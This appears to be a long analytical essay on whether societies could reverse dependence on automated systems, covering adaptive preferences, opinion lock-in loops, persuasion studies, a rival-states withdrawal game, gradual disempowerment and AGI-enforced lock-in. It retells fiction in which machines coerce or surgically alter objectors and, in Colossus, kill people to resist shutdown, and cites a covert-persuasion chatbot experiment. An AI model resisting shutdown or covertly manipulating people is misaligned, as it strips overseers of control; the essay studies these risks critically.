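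A society could lose effective control over a machine gradually, without anyone breaking a rule. Rost describes legislatures that see a system perform well in one field and sensibly give it authority over another, until little remains for them to do. Each vote is democratic and leaves the right of repeal intact. Similarly, the law could still require human oversight after the overseers could no longer judge what they were approving.

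Citizens may need to keep some work that a machine would do better, because judging when to take back authority takes practice. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued similarly that ordinary people should sit on juries and run local institutions, even where government officials would do it more competently, because this taught them to manage common affairs. He thought that people without such habits could neither run a free constitution nor preserve it.

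## How dependence changes what people want and believe

A government can have the legal powers and trained caseworkers to take a decision back from a machine, yet never do so because voters and officials no longer want to. They may be content because the machine does the work well, because they have got used to having no alternative, or because the machine has influenced what they believe. An opinion poll would show approval in all three cases, but only in some of them is that approval a good reason to leave the machine in charge.

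### Williamson's humanoids

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town and offer every household a free trial. Their one rule, the Prime Directive, is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Underhill, who sells a clumsier kind of robot, doesn't want them, but his wife Aurora accepts the trial while he is out.

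The humanoids start by removing risk. They take away Aurora's needles, stop her from driving and replace her son's football and skates with harmless plastic toys. Next they take away purpose. Underhill's business fails, and his daughter gives up the violin because she could never play as well as her new teachers. On planets the humanoids reached earlier, they have forbidden science because laboratories can be dangerous, and people sit about with nothing to do. Finally, the humanoids remove the capacity to object, using surgery, drugs and hypnosis on people who stay unhappy. When their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them, they operate on his brain. He wakes up calling them wonderful, with no memory of having made them.

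People in the story stop wanting to reverse the arrangement only at this last step. At the start, the humanoid in Underhill's house says that it will leave if Aurora asks it to. Underhill tries to persuade her, but she has just had her hair done and eaten a magnificent dinner, and he gives in when she is close to tears. Comfort and dependence never reconcile her to the arrangement. Underhill later finds her crying because she hates the humanoids and wants to be rid of them, but by then they will not go.

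In the last scene, Underhill is terrified of having the same operation as Sledge, so he tells his humanoid that he is perfectly happy. A survey of the town would count both men as satisfied, even though Underhill is lying.

Williamson may have been too optimistic about how long people would keep objecting. Forster's characters came to worship their Machine without surgery, and if people adjust to an arrangement by themselves, a government doesn't need to operate on them to stop them objecting.

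### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call this adjustment adaptive preference, a term from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. A preference is adaptive, in Elster's sense, when someone comes to want less because less is available, without noticing the cause. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content, as the Stoics advised, and from learning something new about the options. A claimant who can no longer speak to a caseworker might conclude that doing so was always a waste of time. The claimant may have learned that the automated office really is better, or may have formed an adaptive preference.

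The economist Amartya Sen used a survey from India to show how far people can adapt to deprivation. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, researchers near Calcutta asked people about their health. Nearly half of widowers described theirs as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen argued that the widows had learned to expect very little, so aid distributed according to people's complaints would have gone to the widowers instead.

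Losing an option can also make people want it more. Aurora is an example. So we cannot predict whether the public will miss human officials just from knowing that they were removed. Time probably matters, since people who have never dealt with a human official have no lost option to resent.

### By whose standard is it a loss?

If people have adapted to automated benefit decisions and a large majority now approves of them, anyone who calls this a loss has to say what standard they are judging it by.

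If we judge by people's present preferences, they have lost nothing. This standard respects their own judgment, but it also implies that Sledge lost nothing on the operating table. Judging by their earlier preferences gives the right answer about Sledge, but it also gives the dead a say over the living, which Jefferson opposed. And people in 1800 would have disliked many things their descendants had good reason to value.

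The philosopher Martha Nussbaum does not rely on preferences alone. She lists capabilities that a decent society owes everyone, whether or not they ask for them, including the ability to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. By that standard, a contented population with no say over its machines has lost something it was owed. The usual objection is that this is paternalistic. The humanoids illustrate the worry when they tell Underhill that human beings cannot distinguish good from evil, and use this to justify ignoring what he says he wants. Nussbaum's list protects choice, which the humanoids do not, but somebody still has to decide what goes on the list and when it should override a majority.

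Another approach looks at how people came to have a preference. The philosopher John Christman argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted the process that produced it, had they been paying attention to it. Sledge's new contentment fails this test because he fought the process, while the preference of a claimant who has used both kinds of office and chosen the automated one passes. However, a system might also shape people's views about which influences are acceptable, so that they would approve of the process that changed them. Even so, Christman's test suits a government better than the others, because officials can investigate how an opinion arose without first deciding what everyone ought to want.

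### Informed preference, habit and manufactured preference

People's approval of an automated system can have at least three sources. It can be an informed preference, when people know what they gave up and think the exchange was worth it. It can be habit, when people stay with what is familiar because changing takes effort. It can also be a manufactured preference, which the system itself produced, for example by controlling what people hear about its results.

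The best way to identify an informed preference is to let people experience both arrangements. Stockholm did this with a charge for driving into the city. Most residents opposed it beforehand. The city ran the charge from January to July 2006, suspended it, and held a referendum that September, in which a narrow majority voted to bring it back. These voters had recently lived with and without the charge, so their approval is much better evidence of an informed preference than a poll in a city that had charged drivers for thirty years.

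A trial of this kind has to last long enough for habit to weaken. People who have used an automated office for a decade will find a staffed one slow and irritating in the first week, and their complaints would be weak evidence of which they would choose after six months. To detect a manufactured preference, researchers have to change the information people receive instead. If claimants approve of the system because its own website reports that 99 per cent of decisions are correct, learning that an independent audit found 90 per cent should change some minds.

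People often support a system for several reasons at once. The same person might like filing claims online for good reasons, dread learning a new procedure, and overestimate the system's accuracy because the agency publishes only its successes. The support that matters for reversal is the support that would remain after a fair trial of the alternative and an honest audit of the current system.

Comparing automated and human-run services fairly gets harder as time passes. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that the people best placed to compare two pleasures are those who have experienced both. Once nobody in a country remembers a benefits office staffed by people, nobody can compare it with the automated system from experience unless the country builds such an office and trains people to run it. The country would therefore have to spend much of what it would cost to return the work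 to humans just to find out whether people wanted that.

### Preference inversion

People's loss of skill and their approval of relying on AI may also reinforce each other. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) say this ends in "preference inversion", when a person prefers to keep delegating a task to AI, can no longer do it unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. People who delegate because the AI is better at the task are simply being efficient if they could still do it themselves or accurately recognise what they have given up. If preference inversion were common, few people would want to take the work back, so better-designed software would not be enough to restore human control.

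Margondai and colleagues theorize that each use of AI takes away a little independent practice without the user noticing, and that beyond some threshold, returning to unaided work becomes much harder. They describe their paper as theoretical and say its main constructs still need testing. Researchers have mostly measured skill. For instance, the paper cites the Polish colonoscopy study and research in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way.

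A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which the paper also discusses, comes closest to providing evidence about preferences. When software made people think for themselves before or while they saw an AI's recommendation, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but they found the task more effortful and liked the software less. People can therefore prefer a design that leads them to make more mistakes, at least within a single session. This does not demonstrate preference inversion, because none of these studies established all three conditions in the same people.

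The theory is testable. If a threshold exists, each person's unaided performance should hold up as they delegate more and then drop sharply, whereas ordinary forgetting would produce a steadier decline. Researchers would have to track individuals to see the difference, because people would reach their thresholds at different times and the average could look like a smooth slope. The theory also predicts that people past the threshold will be unusually reluctant to stop using AI. That reluctance wouldn't show that they deny losing the skill, because people who know they have lost it also have good reason to keep using AI. To test for denial, researchers could ask caseworkers how many claims they would decide correctly without AI, and then have them decide some.

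The third condition also needs tightening. Someone who learned to use logarithm tables at school, has forgotten how, prefers a calculator and says that nothing of value has been lost seems to meet all three conditions, yet that person is right about the facts and has made a reasonable judgment about what matters. The definition works well for people who wrongly believe they could still do the task. For people who know they can't and don't mind, calling their attitude an inversion again raises the question of whose standard applies. The definition also leaves out people born after the change, who never had the skill to lose and will eventually be most of the electorate.

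### The Lock-in Hypothesis

A system can change what people believe without anyone intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop between language models and their users. Developers train models on what people write and on the answers people prefer. People learn from the models, and what they then write and prefer becomes training data for new models. If each side treats the other as an independent source, both count the same evidence several times. Someone who tells a chatbot that automated decisions are fair may hear the same opinion from a later version and take it as confirmation from a neutral party.

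Qiu and colleagues model this with *N* agents who all try to estimate the same number, such as the percentage of benefit decisions that a system gets wrong. At each step, every agent makes its own new measurement, which is noisy but right on average. The agents also hear what certain others believe and how confident those others are.

A trust matrix is a table with one row and one column for each agent. The entry in row *i*, column *j* is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*'s stated confidence. A weight of 0 means that *i* ignores *j*, 1 means that *i* trusts *j*'s belief as much as its own, and a weight above 1 means that *i* trusts *j*'s belief more than its own.

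Whether a false belief becomes permanent depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. This is roughly the factor by which recycled confidence grows or shrinks at each step in the long run. If it is below 1, old confidence fades, new measurements keep their influence, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady amount, so later evidence hardly counts. At least one agent is then certain to settle on a wrong value, and when the agents are a language model and its users, all of them do.

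In that case, one agent is the model and the other *N* − 1 are people who talk only to the model. The model gives each person's belief the weight λ₁, and each person gives the model's belief the weight λ₂. Confidence that starts in the model passes to *N* − 1 people and comes back from all of them, so a round trip multiplies it by (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. The spectral radius is the square root of this number, because a round trip takes two steps. It exceeds 1 when

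(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The paper's example has 100 users (*N* = 101), so the condition holds whenever both weights are above 0.1. People and the model can discount each other's confidence almost tenfold and still end up with a permanent error. If both weights are 0.2, each round trip multiplies old confidence by four. Under the paper's equations, the first two rounds of measurements then end up with three-quarters of the total weight in everyone's beliefs, however many rounds follow.

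The result is less alarming than it sounds, partly because "false" here means not exactly true. In this example, users make 200 independent measurements in the first two rounds, and the errors largely cancel out. By the same equations, the group would typically settle on a value that misses the truth by less than a tenth of one person's usual error. The main danger is a mistake that most people share at the start, such as believing that computers rarely make errors, because the group would later be too confident to correct it.

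The size of the group also matters less than the formula suggests. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the language model averaged its users, so that each had a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, and people would have to trust the model more than they trust themselves. That seems less likely among the general public than in a benefits office where caseworkers must justify every departure from the software's recommendation and the agency trains the next version on their decisions. The agency would see caseworkers agreeing with the software more each year and might conclude that the software was becoming more accurate.

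#### Simulations and usage data

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to see how the loop might work with opinions in ordinary language. Each person began with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, which knew only what they had told it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from 0.5, close to the middle, to around 0.9.

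The formal model's averaging cannot easily explain that shift, because a weighted average of balanced opinions should stay near the middle. Something else must have pushed opinions to one side, perhaps the way this language model summarises arguments. The researchers also told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the world. The simulations therefore show how copies of a language model behave under these instructions, and people may behave differently.

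The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over time, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

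A sudden change of trend on the day of a switch to a new version is suggestive, since most other influences change gradually. But it shows at most that the new version affected the conversations. It supports the loop only if the version had this effect because of what it had learned from users. A model that was better at one popular task could reduce variety too, by attracting more people with that task. The measure also covers what people write about rather than what they believe, and a thousand users who all ask about abortion may disagree about it completely. Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and recommend randomised trials.

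The formal model omits several things that would weaken the loop. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that language models acquire from sources other than people, but do not settle how strong these are. People also talk to one another and can consult competing models. An automated benefits system also has consequences that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as a family not receiving its rent money. Aurora's resentment of the humanoids came from living with them, and a loop of shared opinion would have to overcome that sort of experience.

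### What persuasion experiments measure

A system might change minds faster if someone instructed it to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

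| | Covert persuasion, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which mostly assigned people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Other evidence is consistent with this conclusion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's opinions when researchers told them to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect without that instruction. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) observes that AI now beats champion debaters in experiments, but finds no sign of comparable persuasion outside them.

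This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly turn a population against its own opinions within a couple of months. It is much weaker evidence about what happens over decades, which depends on how quickly small effects fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of an open conversation remained after a month. Suppose that covert persuasion adds one point every eight weeks, and that 40 per cent of each gain remains after a month. An eight-week experiment cannot distinguish between two possible outcomes. If the remainder keeps fading by 60 per cent a month, the total levels off at little more than one point. If the remainder is permanent, the total grows by 0.4 points every eight weeks and reaches about 26 points in ten years.

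It also did not test the kinds of influence that would most affect reversal. The chatbot argued against participants' existing opinions, whereas the loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* strengthens the opinions people already hold, which may be easier. Participants could still read the news and talk to friends whose chatbots had no such instructions. The reassurance that people can avoid persuasion also applies less well to a government system that they have to use. People can also develop adaptive preferences without being persuaded, simply because they have no alternative.

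To find out whether people adapt to automated government, researchers would need to vary people's access to human officials. A benefits agency could keep caseworkers in some randomly chosen districts and automate the rest. After several years, it could let claimants in every district use each kind of office for six months and then ask which they would keep. If claimants in the automated districts preferred automation before the trial but not after it, their earlier approval would have come more from habit or adaptation than from the system's merits.

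## How rivalry between states and firms discourages withdrawal

A country may keep its machines because a rival is keeping its own, even if it has trained officials, the legal power to switch the machines off and a public that wants them gone. Its government may agree with the machines' critics but think it too dangerous to withdraw alone.

### The withdrawal game

Suppose two rival states, East and West, both rely on machines to run their industries and armed forces. Each can keep the machines or withdraw them. In the table, higher numbers mean better results for that state.

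| | East relies | East withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| West relies | West 2, East 2 | West 4, East 0 |
| West withdraws | West 0, East 4 | West 3, East 3 |

Two states, East and West, would both be better off if both withdrew from relying on machines (a payoff of 3 each) than if both relied on them (2 each). But if East relies on machines, West gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by withdrawing. If East withdraws, West gets 4 by relying on machines and 3 by withdrawing. West therefore does better with machines whatever East does, and the same is true for East, so both keep their machines and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to withdraw don't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

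Verification can help. Suppose the two states agree to withdraw, and inspectors have a chance *p* of catching a state that secretly keeps its machines. If they catch one, the other state goes back to its own machines at once, and both get 2. A cheat can then expect

4 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 4 − 2*p*

Whenever *p* is above one half, this is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement, so the inspectors don't have to be perfect. But an honest state still takes a risk. If *p* is three-quarters, a cheat expects 2.5 and the deceived state expects 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would have had by never withdrawing. Inspection makes an agreement possible, but with these numbers each side should withdraw only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

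The calculation also assumes that a deceived state can restart its machines immediately. If restarting took years, a state that cheated would gain more, and the honest state it deceived would lose more. A state may therefore feel safer shutting down its machines if it keeps them in working order, although stored machines also make cheating easier.

States that deal with each other year after year may not need inspectors if each can see afterwards what the other did. A state that breaks the agreement gets a payoff of 4 for one year and then 2 every year, instead of 3 every year. This leaves it worse off if it gives each year more than half the weight of the year before. The reasoning fails when a single year's lead is permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the first state to fully automate AI research might keep its advantage indefinitely. It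 also considers a voluntary halt to AI development implausible, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. It proposes relying instead on states' threats to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. Such threats would make the payoff of 4 harder to get, but they are aimed at attempts to build overwhelmingly powerful AI, so they would do little about the everyday pressure to automate factories and ministries.

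The result also changes if the states rank the outcomes differently. Suppose being the only state to rely on machines is worth just 2.5, perhaps because the machines endanger their owner as much as its rival. Withdrawal is then the best response to withdrawal even without inspectors, though each state must be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will withdraw before taking the risk. For some work, the other state's choice hardly matters. New Zealand, for example, could return its benefit reviews to caseworkers without putting itself at risk from Australia's software. Rivalry is therefore a good explanation of why states would keep automated weapons and industries, but not of why they keep automated welfare offices.

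Competing firms face the same problem as rival states, but they usually have a government above them. If two banks would both prefer to have people approve loans, but each fears losing customers to the other's faster software, a law can make both switch to human approval on the same day. States have no such authority above them, and a national law may not apply to a foreign competitor.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

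The game assumes that each government wants what is good for its people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could also weaken governments' reasons to care about their people.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and think.
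3. If AI can do that work, the need for people shrinks. They lose the influence that came from it, and their deliberate choices carry less weight too.
4. Competition punishes those who hold back. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to faster rivals, and a state that does so loses power to other states.
5. The losses spread. Firms that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them to replace more people.
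6. People could eventually be unable to direct their institutions or even secure basic necessities, without any machine having tried to seize power.

Some evidence supports the claim that governments serve their people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. They add that soldiers and police, like the Berlin officials who defied Kapp, can refuse a government's orders. Automated security forces would remove that restraint, and might also predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

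But people can be protected even when they are not needed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people pay less tax than workers and do not fight, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Institutions that people built when they were needed may go on serving them afterwards, so path dependence can work in people's favour. It is less clear how long this would last if nearly everyone were in the same position as pensioners and rival states were spending the money used to support them on something else.

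The claim about competition is stronger because it does not require anybody to want the result. People must be trained one at a time, whereas a firm can copy software for the price of computing power. Employers also pay minimum wages, payroll taxes and the cost of safety rules when they employ people, but few equivalents when they use AI. Competition can do damage even before AI can do the work, since firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect it to replace. A government could correct some of this alone, for instance by taxing AI revenue, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They regard such measures mainly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries held back, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least control.

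Using the state to protect people from the market also carries a risk. If AI takes over most work and the government supports everyone by taxing AI, people rely on the government for their income, but the government no longer relies on taxing what they earn. This gives the government more power over its citizens and makes it harder for them to influence it.

This suggests how the withdrawal game could get worse. The payoff of 3 that each state gets when both withdraw presumably reflects what its people would gain. If governments no longer needed their people, they might prefer joint reliance on machines to joint withdrawal. Inspectors would then be no use, since neither government would want the agreement they were supposed to protect.

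### How delay raises the cost

Hendrycks and colleagues call a similar process the erosion of control. Once AI sets the pace of business, managers need more AI to keep up. Essential services come to depend on it while people lose the skills to take over, so switching it off would take away people's livelihoods. Governments also cannot remove AI from their armed forces without exposing the country to rivals that keep it. Control is lost through a series of sensible decisions that each save time or money, without anyone deciding to give it up.

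In the withdrawal game, this would make joint withdrawal less attractive over time. If the value of joint withdrawal to each state fell from 3 to 1, both would prefer to keep their machines even if inspectors could catch all cheating. States that fail to agree while both would gain from withdrawing may later have no reason to agree.

Hendrycks and colleagues' account is brief and offers no case in which this has happened. They compare AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without enormous harm. The comparison supports their point about the harm of shutting AI off but not their point about losing control of it, because engineers and regulators still decide how grids run and few people want to be without them. To lose control of a system, people must also become unable to change how it works. The paper recommends that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into military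 command, so even writers who fear the erosion of control see little choice but to take part in it.

### Jedlička's critique

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He accepts that they improve on stories of sudden takeover by including the economy, politics and culture. But he thinks they still treat technology as the main force and people as onlookers, so that each loss of human influence makes the next more likely and almost nothing counteracts it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through.

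People could resist AI because of what they believe about it, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, public anger at AI over layoffs that bad management caused can still start a political movement. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the rural riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He also mentions recent hunger strikes against AI development and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on its use. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it.

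Psychology could also divide people. Some become attached to AI companions and might defend the companies that provide them. Others resist a system because they resent how it limits their choices.

Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both AI companies and public debate. These differences make several paths more likely than a single worldwide decline.

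His most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI advances explosively. A social singularity would be an upheaval, caused by the expectation of that point, strong enough to change how people develop or govern AI. It could happen first and prevent the technological singularity, making the prediction self-defeating.

The objection about resistance is a serious one, because Kulveit and colleagues write little about conflict. They do answer it in their paper by suggesting that AI-equipped security forces could make protest ineffective, but Jedlička objects that they assume this. Much depends on timing, because the old restraints apply if people rebel while the police and army are still human, and a social singularity would by definition come early. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI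 Governance* that contesting automated decisions takes expertise and institutions that decay as people use them less, which is a reason to doubt that resistance will be effective in time. In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return came after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a register for contesting decisions delayed it to 25 to 35 years but did not prevent it. The delay follows from the equations Sahoo chose, so it illustrates the argument but is not a forecast.

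Resistance can also fail. The Luddites fought hard, and the textile industry mechanised anyway. People could strike and riot often and still end up with little influence, so showing that they would resist does not refute *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The objection about different countries is weaker than it looks, because competition works through such differences. In the withdrawal game, the state that gets 0 is the one that chose a different path from its rival. Jedlička would need to show that cautious countries can stay cautious without losing too much wealth or security. A rich bloc like the European Union may well be able to, but he doesn't make the case in detail.

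He also admits that he does not specify the conditions under which each mechanism would prevail, and that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before any revolt. A failed revolt might even strengthen the existing order. The critique gives good reason to be less confident that rivalry will determine the outcome, but it does not establish how much less.

### Butler, *Erewhon* and *Dune*

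The idea of giving up machines altogether is much older than computers. In 1863, Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a satirical letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He proposed that machines were evolving, with people rather than nature selecting the better designs. He predicted that humans would become to machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and would probably live comfortably. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and wrote that objecting that this was impossible only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

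The argument confuses dependence with servitude, although it is clever in making the most natural objection count as evidence for it. The world could not feed its population without farming, but we do not conclude that people serve wheat. Butler also points out that machines would be helpless without people to fuel, repair and build them. If depending on something made one its servant, machines would serve us as much as we served them, and we could not use the test to tell who was in charge.

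The withdrawal game shows another gap in the argument. Fear of each other keeps East and West from giving up their machines, even though the machines have no power over them and may have no aims at all.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. As in Mill's case of slavery, when people can't leave, their staying doesn't show that they are content, so someone has to check whose purposes the machines serve.

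The novel *Erewhon* (1872) develops the letter into the history of a remote country where a scholar's treatise against machines persuades people to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. In an early version of the argument from competition, the scholar writes that machines cannot fight one another, so people do it for them, and whoever fails to adopt the best machines falls behind and suffers. He also concedes that people would die out within weeks if they lost all their tools and the knowledge to make more, so he asks them to destroy only the machines they can do without.

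Civil war follows and kills half the population. The opponents of machines fight with every known improvement in weaponry and invent several more. Even people who want to abolish machines need them while their enemies have them. After the opponents of machines win, they burn the workshops and the technical books. Centuries later, scholars study the surviving machines as curiosities that nobody would consider using.

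Erewhon's abolition of machines lasts partly because mountains cut the country off from others that still have them. In the game, Erewhon has been getting a payoff of 3 because outsiders didn't know it existed. When the narrator, an outsider, gets home, he seeks investors for a company that would ship Erewhonians to Queensland to work on sugar plantations.

According to Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, Butler's letter is thought to have inspired the Butlerian Jihad, the ancient war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). A character in the novel explains that people handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this let other people with machines enslave them. Herbert's version does not require machines to have ambitions, and it avoids the confusion in Butler's letter.

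*Dune* also offers an answer to the problem of rivalry. After the war, a religious commandment forbids machines that imitate the human mind. It applies across the whole empire, so people who obey it rarely have to compete with people who don't. (A single world government might achieve the same, with dangers of its own.) To replace computers, some people must train from childhood to do calculations. Navigators guide spaceships with the help of a drug that comes from only one planet, so people now depend on whoever controls that planet instead of on machines.

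### Japan and the gun

The most famous example of a country giving up a powerful technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). The Portuguese brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese gunsmiths were improving them and armies were using them to win major battles. According to Perrin, Japan went back to the sword after 1637 and kept to it until an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". In a passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation, Perrin wrote that it should encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons.

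Historians dispute Perrin's account of Japan, which, if right, would be strong evidence that a society can abandon a military technology it has mastered. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's claim that a country can be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. Later research challenged the story itself. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) examines the part guns played in the period, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) brings together work by Japanese historians who reject Perrin's account as contrary to the records.

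Those records show that guns were common in Japan. Villagers in part of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase during the years when Perrin says Japan was turning away from them. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. The 955 households of one mountain district had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. People used them mainly to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. The government's "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, but officials mostly used it to stop them carrying swords, which were a sign of the warrior class.

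Japan largely gave up shooting at people in domestic disputes. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. Villagers brought guns to protests for signaling, and lords feared they would lose their authority if they shot protesters. By the mid-eighteenth century, the shogunate generally forbade lords to use guns against villagers unless the villagers used them too. This resembles the agreement in the withdrawal game, in which each side holds back as long as the other does. Both sides kept their guns, so neither had to fear being helpless if the understanding broke down. The shogunate could also punish either side, whereas rival states have no central government above them.

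The case is therefore better evidence about limiting the use of a technology than about abolishing it. After a major revolt in 1637 and 1638, in which both sides did shoot to kill, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

Japanese weapons did fall behind European ones, as Perrin says, but isolation probably explains much of this. The shoguns had ended more than a century of civil war and had restricted foreign contact, and no foreign power seriously threatened them for two centuries. Without rivals, they had little reason to pay for better guns. Perry's warships showed how far Japan had fallen behind and restored the incentive to arm, and within twenty years a new government was conscripting a modern army. A state that gave up military AI today would have no comparable period of safety.

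Japan did later disarm its civilians, but on the orders of the American-led occupation, which told the government in 1945 to collect the population's weapons. Officials who had wanted to exempt swords gave way. By the end of March 1946 they had taken 395,891 rifles and 897,786 swords, as well as hunting guns and other arms. An ordinance that June banned most private ownership, and Japan kept the general ban after it regained independence in 1952.

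## Automated institutions that enforce their own permanence

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the president of a future United States of North America responds to rivalry with the Soviet Union by handing the country's nuclear weapons to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. The president expects an unemotional machine to make the world safer. Its builders have deliberately left themselves no way to interfere with it, and in a line that Kirkus Reviews quoted, "no human being can touch Colossus". This makes some military sense, because a deterrent doesn't work if an enemy can switch it off.

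Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and both governments let the machines communicate. When the leaders become alarmed and cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other side's territory, and both refuse to intercept the missiles until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands of people die. Scientists then try to disable the warheads one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates a warhead they have tampered with, and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

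An automated benefits office may be hard to remove because people have lost the skills or the wish to replace it, but the software does nothing to stay in place. A government that depends on such a system can prepare to leave it gradually, for instance by training staff for a few years first. In the novel *Colossus*, Charles Forbin and his colleagues want to get rid of the computer he designed and have some idea how. They fail because Colossus can punish an attempt before it succeeds, and gradual preparation brings that punishment.

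### A constitution with a machine to enforce it

Colossus goes far beyond what its builders wanted, but a machine that did exactly what its founders asked could be just as hard to remove if they had asked it to make their arrangements permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

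The definition of lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about the long run comes from this paper. The philosopher Toby Ord had instead called a feature locked in when it is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid his definition because it requires saying for whom change is impossible. That is awkward when the people or machines in charge could make a change but their makers designed them not to want it. They admit that their own definition treats a dictator's rash decision in the same way as the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

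In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) condenses their proposal into four steps. The steps assume that one government already dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. For example, every military and police robot obeys the constitution and stops anyone from building robots that don't.
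3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It restarts the original AGI from time to time, to check that the working systems have kept to their goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US constitution. Elster thought constitutions lack an enforcer that does not depend on the people they bind, and the whole arrangement would supply one.

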